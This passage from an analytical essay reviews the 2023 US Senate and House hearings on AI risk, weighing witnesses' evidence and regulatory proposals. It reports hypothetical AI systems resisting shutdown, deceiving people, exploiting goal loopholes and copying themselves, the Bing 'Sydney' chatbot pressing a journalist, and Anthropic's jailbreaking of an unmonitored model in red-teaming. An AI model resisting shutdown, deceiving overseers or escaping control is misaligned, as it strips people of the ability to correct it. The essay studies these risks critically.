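Marcus worried more about the systems already on sale. He said they would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale and threaten democracy. His testimony was about catastrophic risk only if that includes the failure of democracy. He said the systems also invented facts, including a sexual harassment accusation against a law professor, and would do the same with medical advice. He was especially frightened by Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and the ability to write code, and he asked whether anyone wanted such tools to be able to order laboratory chemicals. But he said of long-term risk, "I don't think that's where we are right now", and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace a large fraction of human labor, might be fifty years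 off.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, spoke about bias, misinformation and harmful content, and described AI as "just a tool". She is not an AI safety researcher under any definition.

### What they proposed

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman had his ready:

- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away
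- safety standards, with specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release
- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation that went into a model, though regulators would have to lower it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which would be harder to write but more accurate. Ossoff asked for examples, and Altman offered two off the cuff: the ability to help create novel biological agents, and the ability to persuade or manipulate people.

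The second example doesn't fit Altman's argument for licensing very well. Marcus had already told the senators about a study, not yet published, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that finding was right, models already in use had met the threshold. Yet Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI and that current models did not require a new agency. The biological threshold is narrower and fits his argument better.

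Altman also wanted international standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the idea was less naive than it sounded because few companies could train the leading models and the United States had leverage over the supply of chips.

Altman warned that his own plan might slow American companies and let China move ahead, or load small companies with duties that only a firm like OpenAI could afford. He therefore wanted regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. Marcus agreed, and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency appears to act but mostly keeps small competitors out. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy later argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would help small developers, because only rich companies would bear the costs.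 That holds if the threshold is high and stays high, but Altman had said that a threshold based on computation might have to come down.

Marcus's first proposal was a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. A developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. He also wanted a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to senators the following month, Marcus (2023) added that companies should pay for inspections and that the rules needed enforcement.

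The review matches his reading of the March letter he had signed asking for a pause. He told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He thought research could go on, but companies should not release systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred standards that models would have to meet, though he expected that OpenAI would sometimes find a reason to stop. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

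Her own proposal was "precision regulation", which means regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and for risky uses they would have to assess bias and other effects on the public and attest that they had done so. She pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act as a similar approach. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, but she acknowledged that some AI tools might need licenses. She later answered "absolutely" when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

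Montgomery's approach suits hiring, lending and elections, where a known company uses AI for a known purpose and existing regulators could start at once. It is much weaker against catastrophe, because a group that wants to build a weapon will not conduct an impact assessment, and a model that escapes its developer has no use that Congress could have listed. Marcus's review would catch more, but it comes too late to address a model stolen from a laboratory before release, which was close to the case Matheny thought most likely. Of the three, only Altman wanted to require government permission for development as well as release.

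Even Altman sounded more cautious in his written answers. When Kennedy asked what Congress should consider when drafting a law, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, began by saying, as Montgomery might have, that many existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products.

### From the House in June to the Senate in September

Altman's written answers are dated 22 June, the day Matheny appeared before the House Science Committee. That hearing was officially about innovation and the national interest. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the other witnesses included Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's CSET, an investor from Lux Capital, and Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

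In March, Matheny had asked the government to consider a framework without describing one. By June he was publicly recommending licensing, and he also made the case in the Washington Post. Alstott had been circulating this kind of rule privately, and Altman had since endorsed it under oath.

In September, Alstott and Murdick testified about the long-term risks of AI before a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. Alstott emphasized biological dangers. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said afterwards that the testimony had frightened him.

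In his written testimony, Alstott set out six actions for the federal government, noting in a footnote that he was building on Matheny's earlier testimony to Congress. The first was a requirement on large computing clusters that could train powerful AI, which addresses Matheny's concern about hardware. Alstott wrote that domestic oversight was essential but would not be enough, and that the United States would also have to cooperate with its allies and "communicate responsibly" with its competitors.

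Altman had warned that an agency might slow American companies down. Alstott disagreed, writing that his measures would not hold back innovation and would make the country more competitive, because American products would be safe and reliable. That seems too optimistic. Buyers may well prefer reliable systems, but any rule that makes a company do extra work before training a model will delay it somewhat. Alstott would have been more convincing if he had argued that the delay was worth it.

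By the autumn, at least four committees had heard from one or more of these three analysts, who were professionally connected. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which Murdick now ran, and Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the White House before both were at RAND. RAND and CSET also both took money from Open Philanthropy. These connections don't make the analysts wrong, and may simply reflect how few people in Washington knew both AI and biosecurity. Still, a senator who heard the same warning from all three should have treated it as closer to one opinion than three.

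### Weapons and unreliable machines

The analysts mostly described AI as something an enemy might obtain. In Matheny's testimony, the system usually does what its user wants, and the danger depends on who that user is. He therefore proposed tracking chips, watching foreign developers, and preparing for engineered diseases. Marcus thought the systems themselves were the problem. He said that even their makers did not fully understand them and that nobody knew how to build one that understood what harm meant, so he wanted scientists to examine them before public release, regardless of who would use them. In July, Bengio and Russell took this worry much further, warning of machines that people could no longer correct.

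The two groups overlapped. Altman's tests covered both biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and Matheny wanted government systems protected against accidents as well as enemies. Licensing appealed to both sides because an agency could use it to check both a company's security and its models' behavior. But the remedies are not interchangeable, because even a perfect system for tracking chips would not help if an American company trained a model it could not control.

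The weapons argument was probably easier for senators to accept, since biological weapons already exist and governments already spend money defending against them. It is also easier to check, because testers can give people a model and see whether it helps them do dangerous work they could not otherwise do. Matheny reported no such result in his March statement. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, including for dangerous capabilities, but did not say what it had found about weapons.

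## What dangers did Amodei, Bengio and Russell describe on 25 July 2023?

Unlike Altman in May, Amodei outlined a finding about weapons. Anthropic had studied whether AI could help people misuse biology and believed a serious danger was two to three years away. Bengio and Russell were more worried that people would lose control of machines more capable than humans, and they relied less on tests than on arguments about how AI systems pursue goals. The three witnesses' written statements contain much of their evidence and several caveats that they left out when they spoke.

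### Amodei's three periods

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and propaganda, already existed or soon would. In the medium term, two to three years away, he thought models might be good enough at science and engineering for someone to cause large-scale destruction with them, especially through biology. The same skills might change the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks would come from systems that act in the world on their own instead of just talking to users. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity.

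Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but said little more about them. He wrote that it was hard to make policy about risks so abstract and distant, and that it might be best to work on nearer dangers first, as practice. So although he had signed the May statement about extinction, he focused his opening remarks on biological weapons.

### What Anthropic tested

Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said this was one of the things that kept the country safe from attacks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply this knowledge. They found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

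The senators heard little else about the study. The next day Anthropic published a longer account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). "Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours on this with the experts. They used a private version of the model, without the monitoring that covers the public one, and learned to "jailbreak" it, or get it to answer questions it would normally refuse. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most areas but frequent in some, and there were signs that larger models were more capable.

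Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some new tasks possible. It thought both effects were "likely small today". But it still wanted to run several experiments, including one to measure how much more a model helps than a search engine does. When Amodei testified, the company seems to have had only expert opinion on that comparison, which was the most important one. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told the eighth forum that his firm's work with model developers since February had included controlled experiments. Anthropic later ran small studies that compared novices who had a model with novices who did not.

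Using experts as testers is also a problem, because they know what to ask and can recognize a correct answer. Novices can't do either very well, and Amodei was mainly worried about what novices might become able to do. On the other hand, 150 hours is not very long, and a determined attacker might get more out of a model than the experts did. The study also tested only what the model could tell people, not whether anyone could use the information in a laboratory.

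The other two witnesses cited some public evidence. Russell's written statement, published online as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), described an experiment in which chatbots took an hour to give students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advice about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Bengio cited the same experiment. Russell did not report any comparison with students who had only a search engine, or any test of whether the students could have followed the advice. He also described a drug-discovery system that its developers had used to search for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, though making a weapon from one would take much more work.

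### The forecast of two to three years

Amodei told the senators that "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would soon fill in all the missing steps. He based this on a rule of thumb that estimates an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one or two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

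Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. The total would be 32 to 400 times the starting level after two years, and about 180 to 8,000 times after three. These figures measure what goes into a model, and Amodei did not explain how much more of it a model would need before it could supply a missing step in biology. His example of progress, that chatbots had learned to tell good jokes within two years, is true but doesn't help much in estimating that amount.

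Amodei gave a better explanation about a week after the hearing, to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He said much of the missing knowledge was practical, such as how to tell what went wrong when a laboratory procedure failed. Models mostly couldn't provide it yet, and when they could, they sometimes made things up, which was "keeping us safe". But Anthropic had compared its results with those of earlier models and seen a clear trend. Amodei had also seen other abilities appear rather suddenly, as when GPT-3 learned arithmetic. Such jumps are a good reason to worry early, but they also make the date less certain, because they are hard to predict from a smooth curve.

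A model's failures in 2023 may not have been very reassuring for another reason. Anthropic pointed out that doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the attacker depends on the model for each of them, and one wrong answer ruins the plan. A model that is right half the time at each step will get the whole plan right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per step it will succeed about 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. The example is artificial, since real steps differ in difficulty and people can notice some mistakes, but it shows how a model could look almost harmless until shortly before it became dangerous. Judging how close that point was would require the model's actual success rates, which Anthropic did not publish.

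Even if a model supplied all the missing knowledge, someone would still have to want to carry out an attack, obtain materials and do the work. Amodei partly allowed for this by writing only that AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" for a large attack. He also made the forecast conditional on nobody putting suitable safeguards in place. He left that condition out of his opening remarks but included it near the end of the hearing, when he named 2025 and 2026, and "maybe even some chance of 2024", as the years to worry about.

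Patel objected that people in AI had given similar warnings before. Amodei had helped write OpenAI's announcement that it would hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and by 2023 that fear looked laughable. Amodei replied that OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment in being careful, and that he now had far more evidence. He then gave rough odds for his biology forecast: "It could be 50-50." He had told the senators only that there was a "substantial risk", without giving a figure.

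The senators could have checked very little of Amodei's account on the day. He described the results only "at a very coarse level of detail", named none of the experts, and said that the government officials he had briefed all found the results disquieting. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. The secrecy was reasonable, since a full report might have helped an attacker, but the public had to trust a company that sold the product. In Amodei's favor, he was telling Congress that his own product showed the first signs of danger, and he wrote that strict testing might slow the whole industry down. No senator asked how often the models had been right, and the printed Senate Judiciary Committee record contains no written follow-up answers from any of the witnesses.

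### Bengio's shorter timeline

Bengio had worked since the 1980s on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for that work. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that he used to expect human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, to take between a few decades and a century. He now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades.

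Bengio had changed his mind mostly because ChatGPT surprised him. Its methods were not revolutionary, but with enough data and computing power they had produced a system that could pass for a person in a text conversation. He still thought such systems lacked something needed for reasoning, but his own research suggested that a breakthrough there might be close. He said the two scientists who shared his award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had shortened their estimates too.

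It makes sense to shorten a forecast when events happen sooner than expected, but it is hard to know by how much. The three experts' forecasts were also not independent, because the same few products had surprised them all. Bengio's new range was wide enough to reflect this uncertainty. He was most concerned about the early end, because scientists and governments would probably not be ready if human-level AI came within five years.

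He also expected machines to far surpass the human level once they reached it, because many connected computers can learn from different data at the same time, and people can copy a program as often as they like, while a human brain ages and dies.

### How Bengio thought control could be lost

Bengio distinguished a system's goals from its ability to achieve them. He compared this to a contract in which one company specifies what it wants and another has the skill to deliver it. A malicious user can give a capable system a harmful goal by changing its instructions. A well-meaning user has a subtler problem, because nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, and the other party can follow its letter while ignoring its purpose. Bengio thought that AI systems would exploit gaps in their goals in the same way, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it.

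Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a capable system might work out that it must not let anyone turn it off. That would put it in conflict with anyone who tried. Bengio acknowledged that this might sound like science fiction but called it "sound and real computer science". He added that people usually fix loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that they might get only a few chances to do so with a superhuman system.

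The logic is sound, but it shows only that resisting shutdown would be useful to a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly and understands its own situation. It doesn't show that companies' training methods will produce such a system, or how likely that is. Bengio cited faults in existing systems as early examples of the same problem, including a chatbot that insulted a user and face recognition that worked much less well for Black people. These faults show that developers get results they didn't intend, but neither system was trying to avoid shutdown.

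To explain how software could do physical harm, Bengio asked readers to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and to consider whether it could copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to do things for it. He argued that safety requires strong guarantees that such things can't happen, and that nobody could give them. This puts the burden of proof on the people building the system. That seems right if the harm could be irreversible, although a skeptic could reply that Bengio had assumed the hardest part, the superhuman ability.

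### The four factors and the factor of 100

Bengio said that governments could influence four things that determine how much harm an AI system does:

- **Access** is about who can use powerful systems and under what rules. Bengio's comparison was with passenger jets, which very few people have permission to fly.
- **Alignment** is about whether a system does what its operators intend, in keeping with society's values. The chatbot that insulted a user failed this test.
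- **Intellectual power** depends on algorithms, computing power and data. A system trained on data from molecular biology can help design medicines, for instance, but the same knowledge can help design a weapon.
- **Scope of action** is what a system is able to affect. One that controls powerful weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

He described these as conditions for major harm, and therefore as points where policy could prevent it. A poorly aligned system may do little damage if it isn't very capable, and a very capable one is less dangerous if it can't act on anything important.

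Later in the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures against dangerous AI were within human reach. Bengio replied that, by his calculations, the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculations, nobody asked about them, and his written statement does not mention them.

Such a number could be derived from the four factors, although Bengio did not say that he had done so. If a disaster needs all four conditions and they are independent, making each about 3.2 times less likely would make the disaster about 100 times less likely, because 3.2 to the fourth power is roughly 100. In practice the conditions are probably related, since a company that skips safety tests may also be careless about who gets access. Bengio said that regulation would not reduce the risk to zero, especially with bad actors who ignore the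 rules.

Bengio also gave no starting probability. A hundredfold cut would reduce a 10 percent risk to 0.1 percent and a 1 percent risk to 0.01 percent, and a government might reasonably spend very different amounts in the two cases. The figure is best taken as a sign that he expected regulation to help a great deal.

### Russell and the King Midas problem

Russell had worked for about ten years on what he called the problem of control, which is how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He began with the field's definition of intelligence, by which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, and if they specify them badly, a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving the wrong thing.

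Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A capable machine with a faulty objective might deceive people, stop them from interfering or acquire more resources, because these actions are useful for almost any objective. Bengio made a similar argument about shutdown. Russell added in a footnote that consciousness is irrelevant, and that a chess program, for example, beats a person by playing better.

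Russell's main real-world example of a misspecified objective was social media. He told the senators that algorithms trained to maximize clicks had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarizing societies. He was more careful in one part of his written statement. There he wrote that theory and simulations suggested the manipulation, that "common sense" would lead one to expect the polarization, and that researchers could not test either properly because the companies withheld their data. The example was therefore plausible but unproven, which senators could not have learned from his spoken testimony alone.

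Russell thought language models make the problem worse because nobody specifies their goals. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write with goals in mind, such as selling something, winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them. He thought a model might pick up these goals from the writing. Different conversations could then trigger different goals, so a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

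Russell gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Russell thought that something in the conversation had activated a "marry me" goal. That is possible, but a model could also produce such text by continuing a kind of story that was common in its training data, without having any goal outside the conversation. Russell also wrote that the language models of 2023 had no memory beyond the current text. A goal that disappears when the chat ends is much less dangerous than one that lasts. He was more convincing in his more modest claim that nobody could reliably tell what goals a model had by examining its internals, despite hundreds of papers on how such models work.

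Russell had some experimental evidence that AI systems can be unreliable. His group had shown that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. This result is a good warning against trusting a system because it usually performs well. It also suggests that some AI systems are less capable than they look, and Russell acknowledged in writing that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory.

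### A piece of the puzzle, and $14 quadrillion

Russell did not think that language models were AGI, by which he meant machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way. He called them "a piece of the puzzle", and said that researchers did not yet know the shape of the piece or what else was needed. The models struggled to make complex plans and still got long additions wrong. He thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to be enough, and that AGI would need several new ideas, including a consistent internal picture of the world and a way to plan over long periods.

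This did not reassure him, because new ideas can come at any time. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a confident dismissal can be proved wrong within a day, but it isn't evidence that AGI was close in 2023, since plenty of other predicted breakthroughs took far longer than their supporters hoped.

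Russell also told the senators that AGI would have a "cash value" of at least $14 quadrillion. He used the figure to explain why companies would be so hard to stop, and compared the money to a magnet that pulls harder as the goal gets closer. The estimate assumes that AGI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would mean increasing world output about tenfold. The figure is the present value of all that future income, not cash that anyone could collect.

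Russell's estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which he did not give. World output was then around $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase would add about $900 trillion a year. If that increase began at once and lasted forever, it would be worth $14 quadrillion at a discount rate of about 6.4 percent, and $30 quadrillion at 3 percent. The exact figure matters little to his argument, because a value a thousand times smaller would still attract enormous investment. He said that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, but the figure he cited in writing, $20 billion for eight organizations over three months, works out at less than $7 billion a month.

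### Timing, misuse and certainty

The Senate Judiciary Committee record doesn't show the witnesses agreeing on when superhuman AI might arrive, although Senator Blumenthal told them, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", and suggested it was perhaps a couple of years off. Amodei's estimate of two to three years referred to biological misuse. He expected truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio corrected Blumenthal, saying it could be a few years or a couple of decades because nobody can predict research. Russell gave no date of his own.

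This reflected a disagreement about how AI progresses. Amodei saw steady, predictable progress driven by chips and algorithms. Russell expected that progress to fall short without new ideas. Bengio's view was in between, since he thought that scale had achieved a great deal but that part of reasoning was still missing. The three also drew different conclusions from Auto-GPT, the tool that had alarmed Marcus in May. Amodei said it was not particularly effective yet, though he found its direction concerning. Russell cited it as a reason not to be complacent about the limits of language models, and Bengio cited it as proof that people could easily turn a chatbot into something that acts on the internet.

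All three took both misuse and loss of control seriously. Amodei put misuse first, Russell put loss of control first, and Bengio gave the two roughly equal space. The two dangers can also combine. Russell warned that a bad actor might deliberately release a capable but unsafe system, and that nobody, including that person, might then be able to control it.

Amodei and Russell also differed about existing safeguards. Amodei said repeatedly that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, was imperfect but improving. Russell compared AI with nuclear power and wrote that this method and similar ones "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

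None of them claimed that catastrophe was certain or gave the senators a probability of human extinction. Bengio wrote that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the most extreme risks and that he leaned toward caution because the harm could be so great. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. Russell thought continuing toward AGI with so little understanding would probably lead to unacceptable risk, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threatened human existence.

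## What did the three July witnesses ask Congress to do?

The three witnesses asked Congress for a mix of tests, licenses, research money and bans. Amodei focused mainly on testing models before release, Bengio on licensing and research, and Russell on forcing misbehaving systems off the market. They differed mostly in emphasis. For example, Russell also supports third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body in the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

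The table lists their main requests. The witnesses often did not say what should happen to a company that broke a rule.

| Witness | Proposal | Who would do what, and when | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Secure the supply chain | The government keeps chips and chipmaking machines from bad actors; leading developers protect stored models from theft | None given |
| Amodei | Mandatory tests | Developers, outsiders and government experts test new models during training and before release | No release until the model passes |
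| Amodei | Measurement research | Congress pays for better ways to test models | Does not apply |
| Bengio | Licenses | Companies and people get a license to work with highly capable systems, and accept audits | Criminal penalties for prohibited systems |
| Bengio | Liability | Developers answer for harm after it happens | Presumably damages |
| Bengio | Safety research | Governments and companies spend as much on safety as on capabilities | Does not apply |
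| Bengio | Countermeasure laboratories | Allied countries prepare defenses against rogue AI | Does not apply |
| Russell | Right to know | Operators tell people when they are dealing with a machine | None given |
| Russell | Ban on algorithms that decide to kill | Nobody may deploy them | None given |
| Russell | Kill switch | Providers build it in, and use it if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers | Recall, since he listed both behaviors as unacceptable |
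| Russell | Forced recall | Providers withdraw a system as soon as it breaks a rule | Possible fines, and no return until the company fixes it |
| Russell | New agency | Congress creates a regulator that can write rules | Does not apply |

### Amodei's supply chain and tests

The supply chain in Amodei's written statement runs from the machines that print circuits on silicon to the trained model on a company's server. A thief who copies the model gets the product of that whole chain without paying for it, so Amodei wanted binding cybersecurity standards for the companies that build frontier models. He also linked this proposal to testing, arguing that a secure lead over other countries would give the United States "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies.

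When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the chips, Amodei said that moving production to the United States might take five to seven years. That part of the plan would be too slow for the biological danger, which he expected in two or three years. Companies could start protecting their stored models much sooner.

Under the testing proposal, a developer would test a new model at regular points during training, so that it could deal with any dangerous ability before continuing. It would test again before release, with help from outsiders and government security experts. Tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse would come first. Others could cover bias, privacy, child safety, or whether a system could escape control. The July commitments to the White House already included some testing, but Amodei wanted a law to require it and keep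 failing models off the market. He accepted that a slowdown in AI development "may be a necessary outcome".

He did not say what score would count as passing, and he admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy. He told the senators that without good measurement, all the regulatory machinery would be "a rubber stamp". So his third request was for Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility for AI researchers.

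One problem is that Congress would be requiring tests before anyone knows which ones work. Amodei proposed letting the rules change as testers learned more, much as people gradually learned what makes airplanes crash. When Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that testers needed a great deal of expertise but thought it mattered more to be able to replace a bad test. Letting the rules change is sensible, but it also gives companies more chances to lobby for easier ones.

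### Bengio's licenses and laboratories

Bengio described a license with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. In his written statement, he added that developers should document their safety work before training, before deployment and afterwards, and register any advanced system trained with more than a set amount of computation. He also wanted governments to use criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, and to scrutinize AI more closely than the drug, transportation or nuclear industries.

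In his written list, he also suggested strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems that might develop their own goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. This could have gone much further than a license. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. According to Russell, the final stage of ChatGPT's training was a form of reinforcement learning based on people's rankings of its answers. The proposal might therefore have stopped a few experiments or most of the industry, depending on what counted as "highly advanced".

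Bengio said little about liability beyond calling for "liability incentives". The usual idea is that a company that must pay for harm will try to prevent it without waiting for a regulator. That could work well for fraud or defamation, but it works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for a pandemic and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. All three witnesses nodded, though, when Blumenthal proposed letting individuals sue as a check on agencies that grow too close to industry.

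Bengio asked for spending on AI safety research to at least equal what the world was investing in making AI more capable. He suggested a mix of incentives for companies and direct funding for nonprofits, but did not say how much each should contribute. Russell told the senators that the money going into AGI start-ups was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds most fields of American science. He thought that no government agency could match the industry's resources, and he expected the threat of recalls to make companies spend more on safety themselves.

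Bengio proposed the countermeasure laboratories in case regulation failed, since some people would ignore any rule. Researchers in AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons would work together on defenses against rogue AI. He wanted the laboratories to be nonprofit and highly secure, with several countries overseeing them jointly. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Having several laboratories would allow for different approaches and protect the other members if one government stopped being democratic.

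Some of this research would be secret, but Bengio wanted every country to follow the same basic safety rules and thought the first agreement should be with China. To build a good defense, the laboratories might need an AI system about as capable as the one they were defending against, and Bengio warned the senators about creating "the problem that we're trying to solve". Shared oversight might help prevent an arms race, but a laboratory could still lose control of its own system.

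### Russell's bans and recalls

Russell wanted AI providers, like drug makers, to have to show that a product met safety criteria before selling it. If they couldn't, he said, "so be it". Because nobody had a good criterion for existential risk, he proposed some minimum requirements and noted that a system could meet them all and still do harm.

The right to know is the simplest of these, but it is hard to enforce for text. Russell said a short machine-written passage would be very difficult to recognize if someone wanted to hide its origin. He described a proposal to keep every model's output in an encrypted store that social media platforms could check. The platforms could then identify text only from models whose operators took part.

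He argued that the ban on algorithms that decide to kill should cover civilian life as well as war, and gave the example of a door camera with a weapon attached. He wrote that the simplest version would keep computers from controlling any device designed to injure people. He acknowledged that a general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, but thought a narrower agreement on nuclear weapons was possible because the United States and China had both said that AI should not make the decision to launch them.

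The kill switch would have to stop a system and all its copies, which would be hard if copies were already running on other people's computers. Russell's more ambitious idea for this problem was to build computers that run a program only after checking that it is safe. At first the check might only confirm that an authorized producer had signed the program. Later, each program could come with a mathematical proof of its safety. Governments could start with the very few companies that can make advanced chips, but Russell called the change "a huge lift".

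When Hawley asked each witness for his top one or two recommendations, Russell again asked for recalls. The offenses that would lead to one ranged from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons. All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious failures, and Russell pointed out that a recall would depend on such reports. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers had ignored product recalls. This should be less of a problem for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because the company can turn it off.

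Russell's defamation rule was so strict that ChatGPT would probably have had to leave the market if the rule had been in force on the day of the hearing. Some of its competitors might have had to follow. Russell seemed willing to accept this. In his own statement, he described ChatGPT inventing crimes and attributing them to an American law professor and an Australian mayor. He expected developers to argue that such behavior was too hard to prevent, and told the senators, "This is no excuse."

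### One model under both rules

Suppose a company trains a new model and the law forbids models to help anyone make a biological weapon. The model gives useful help in one out of every 10,000 attempts to get it. Testers make 1,000 attempts before release. They have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, so the model will probably pass. After release, people make 100,000 more attempts, and about ten succeed. A researcher notices one of these and reports it.

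Under Amodei's regime, a company could follow the law and still release a model that turned out to be dangerous. It would have tested the model during training and before release, with outsiders and government experts taking part. The fault would lie in the test, which the regulator would have to improve for later models. Amodei's written statement has no procedure for dealing with a model like this. But when Blumenthal raised the subject, Amodei said he expected such mistakes to happen at least once and agreed that there had to be a way to recall or modify the model. He proposed no penalty for a company that had tested in good faith.

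Under Russell's rule, the forbidden help would be a breach even though the model had passed its tests. The company would have to withdraw the model immediately and might pay a fine. It could not bring the model back until it had demonstrated that the model would never give such help again, not just that it would do so less often. Since nobody understood how language models worked inside, the company might never be able to prove this, and Russell told the senators that it could go out of business. He hoped this risk would push companies to build systems they understood.

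Amodei's rule would expose the public to mistakes in the tests, while Russell's would shift much of that risk to the company. But a recall comes after the failure, and it cannot take information back from the ten people who already have it. Prevention matters more for biological weapons, and a sensible law would include both rules. Recall alone suits defamation better, because a court can order a correction and damages.

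### A new agency or existing ones

Amodei told the senators that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast. He suggested in writing that NIST oversee the testing. NIST is not a regulator, so Congress would have had to give it or another body the power to stop a release.

Bengio and Russell wanted a single agency. Bengio said that ten agencies regulating AI in its various forms could be useful, but that the country needed one voice when dealing with other governments. He also thought Congress could not write every protection into law, because nobody knew what rules would be necessary in one, two or three years. Russell gave the example of the European Union's AI Act, which had needed a new section for language models because legislators had not considered them when they began drafting.

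Russell also argued that AI would eventually account for most of America's economic output, so it needed an overall regulator. This is less convincing, because if AI spreads that far, the agencies that oversee banks, medicines and aircraft will have to deal with it anyway, and they know those industries better than a new agency would. A single body makes more sense for testing frontier models, since few people know how to do that and scattering them across the government would be wasteful. Amodei's concern about speed still applies, because a new agency takes time to set up and staff.

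### The missing request for a pause

None of the witnesses made a general pause a main request, although Bengio and Russell had signed the letter asking for one four months earlier. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the letter, still supported a pause. On the day of the hearing, its director, Anthony Aguirre (2023), asked in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* for the legal and technical means to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. His other requests were close to what the witnesses wanted, and included audits, licenses and the registration of large computing resources.

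Bengio and Russell did not explain the omission. They may have thought Congress would never agree, and nobody on the panel objected when Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause. Several of their requests could have stopped development anyway. If no company could meet Russell's burden of proof, none could release a new system, and Bengio's list included bans that would last until there was evidence of safety. Such a halt could last much longer than the letter's six months, but it would end when someone showed that a system was safe, which is a better reason to resume than a deadline passing.

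### Open-weight models

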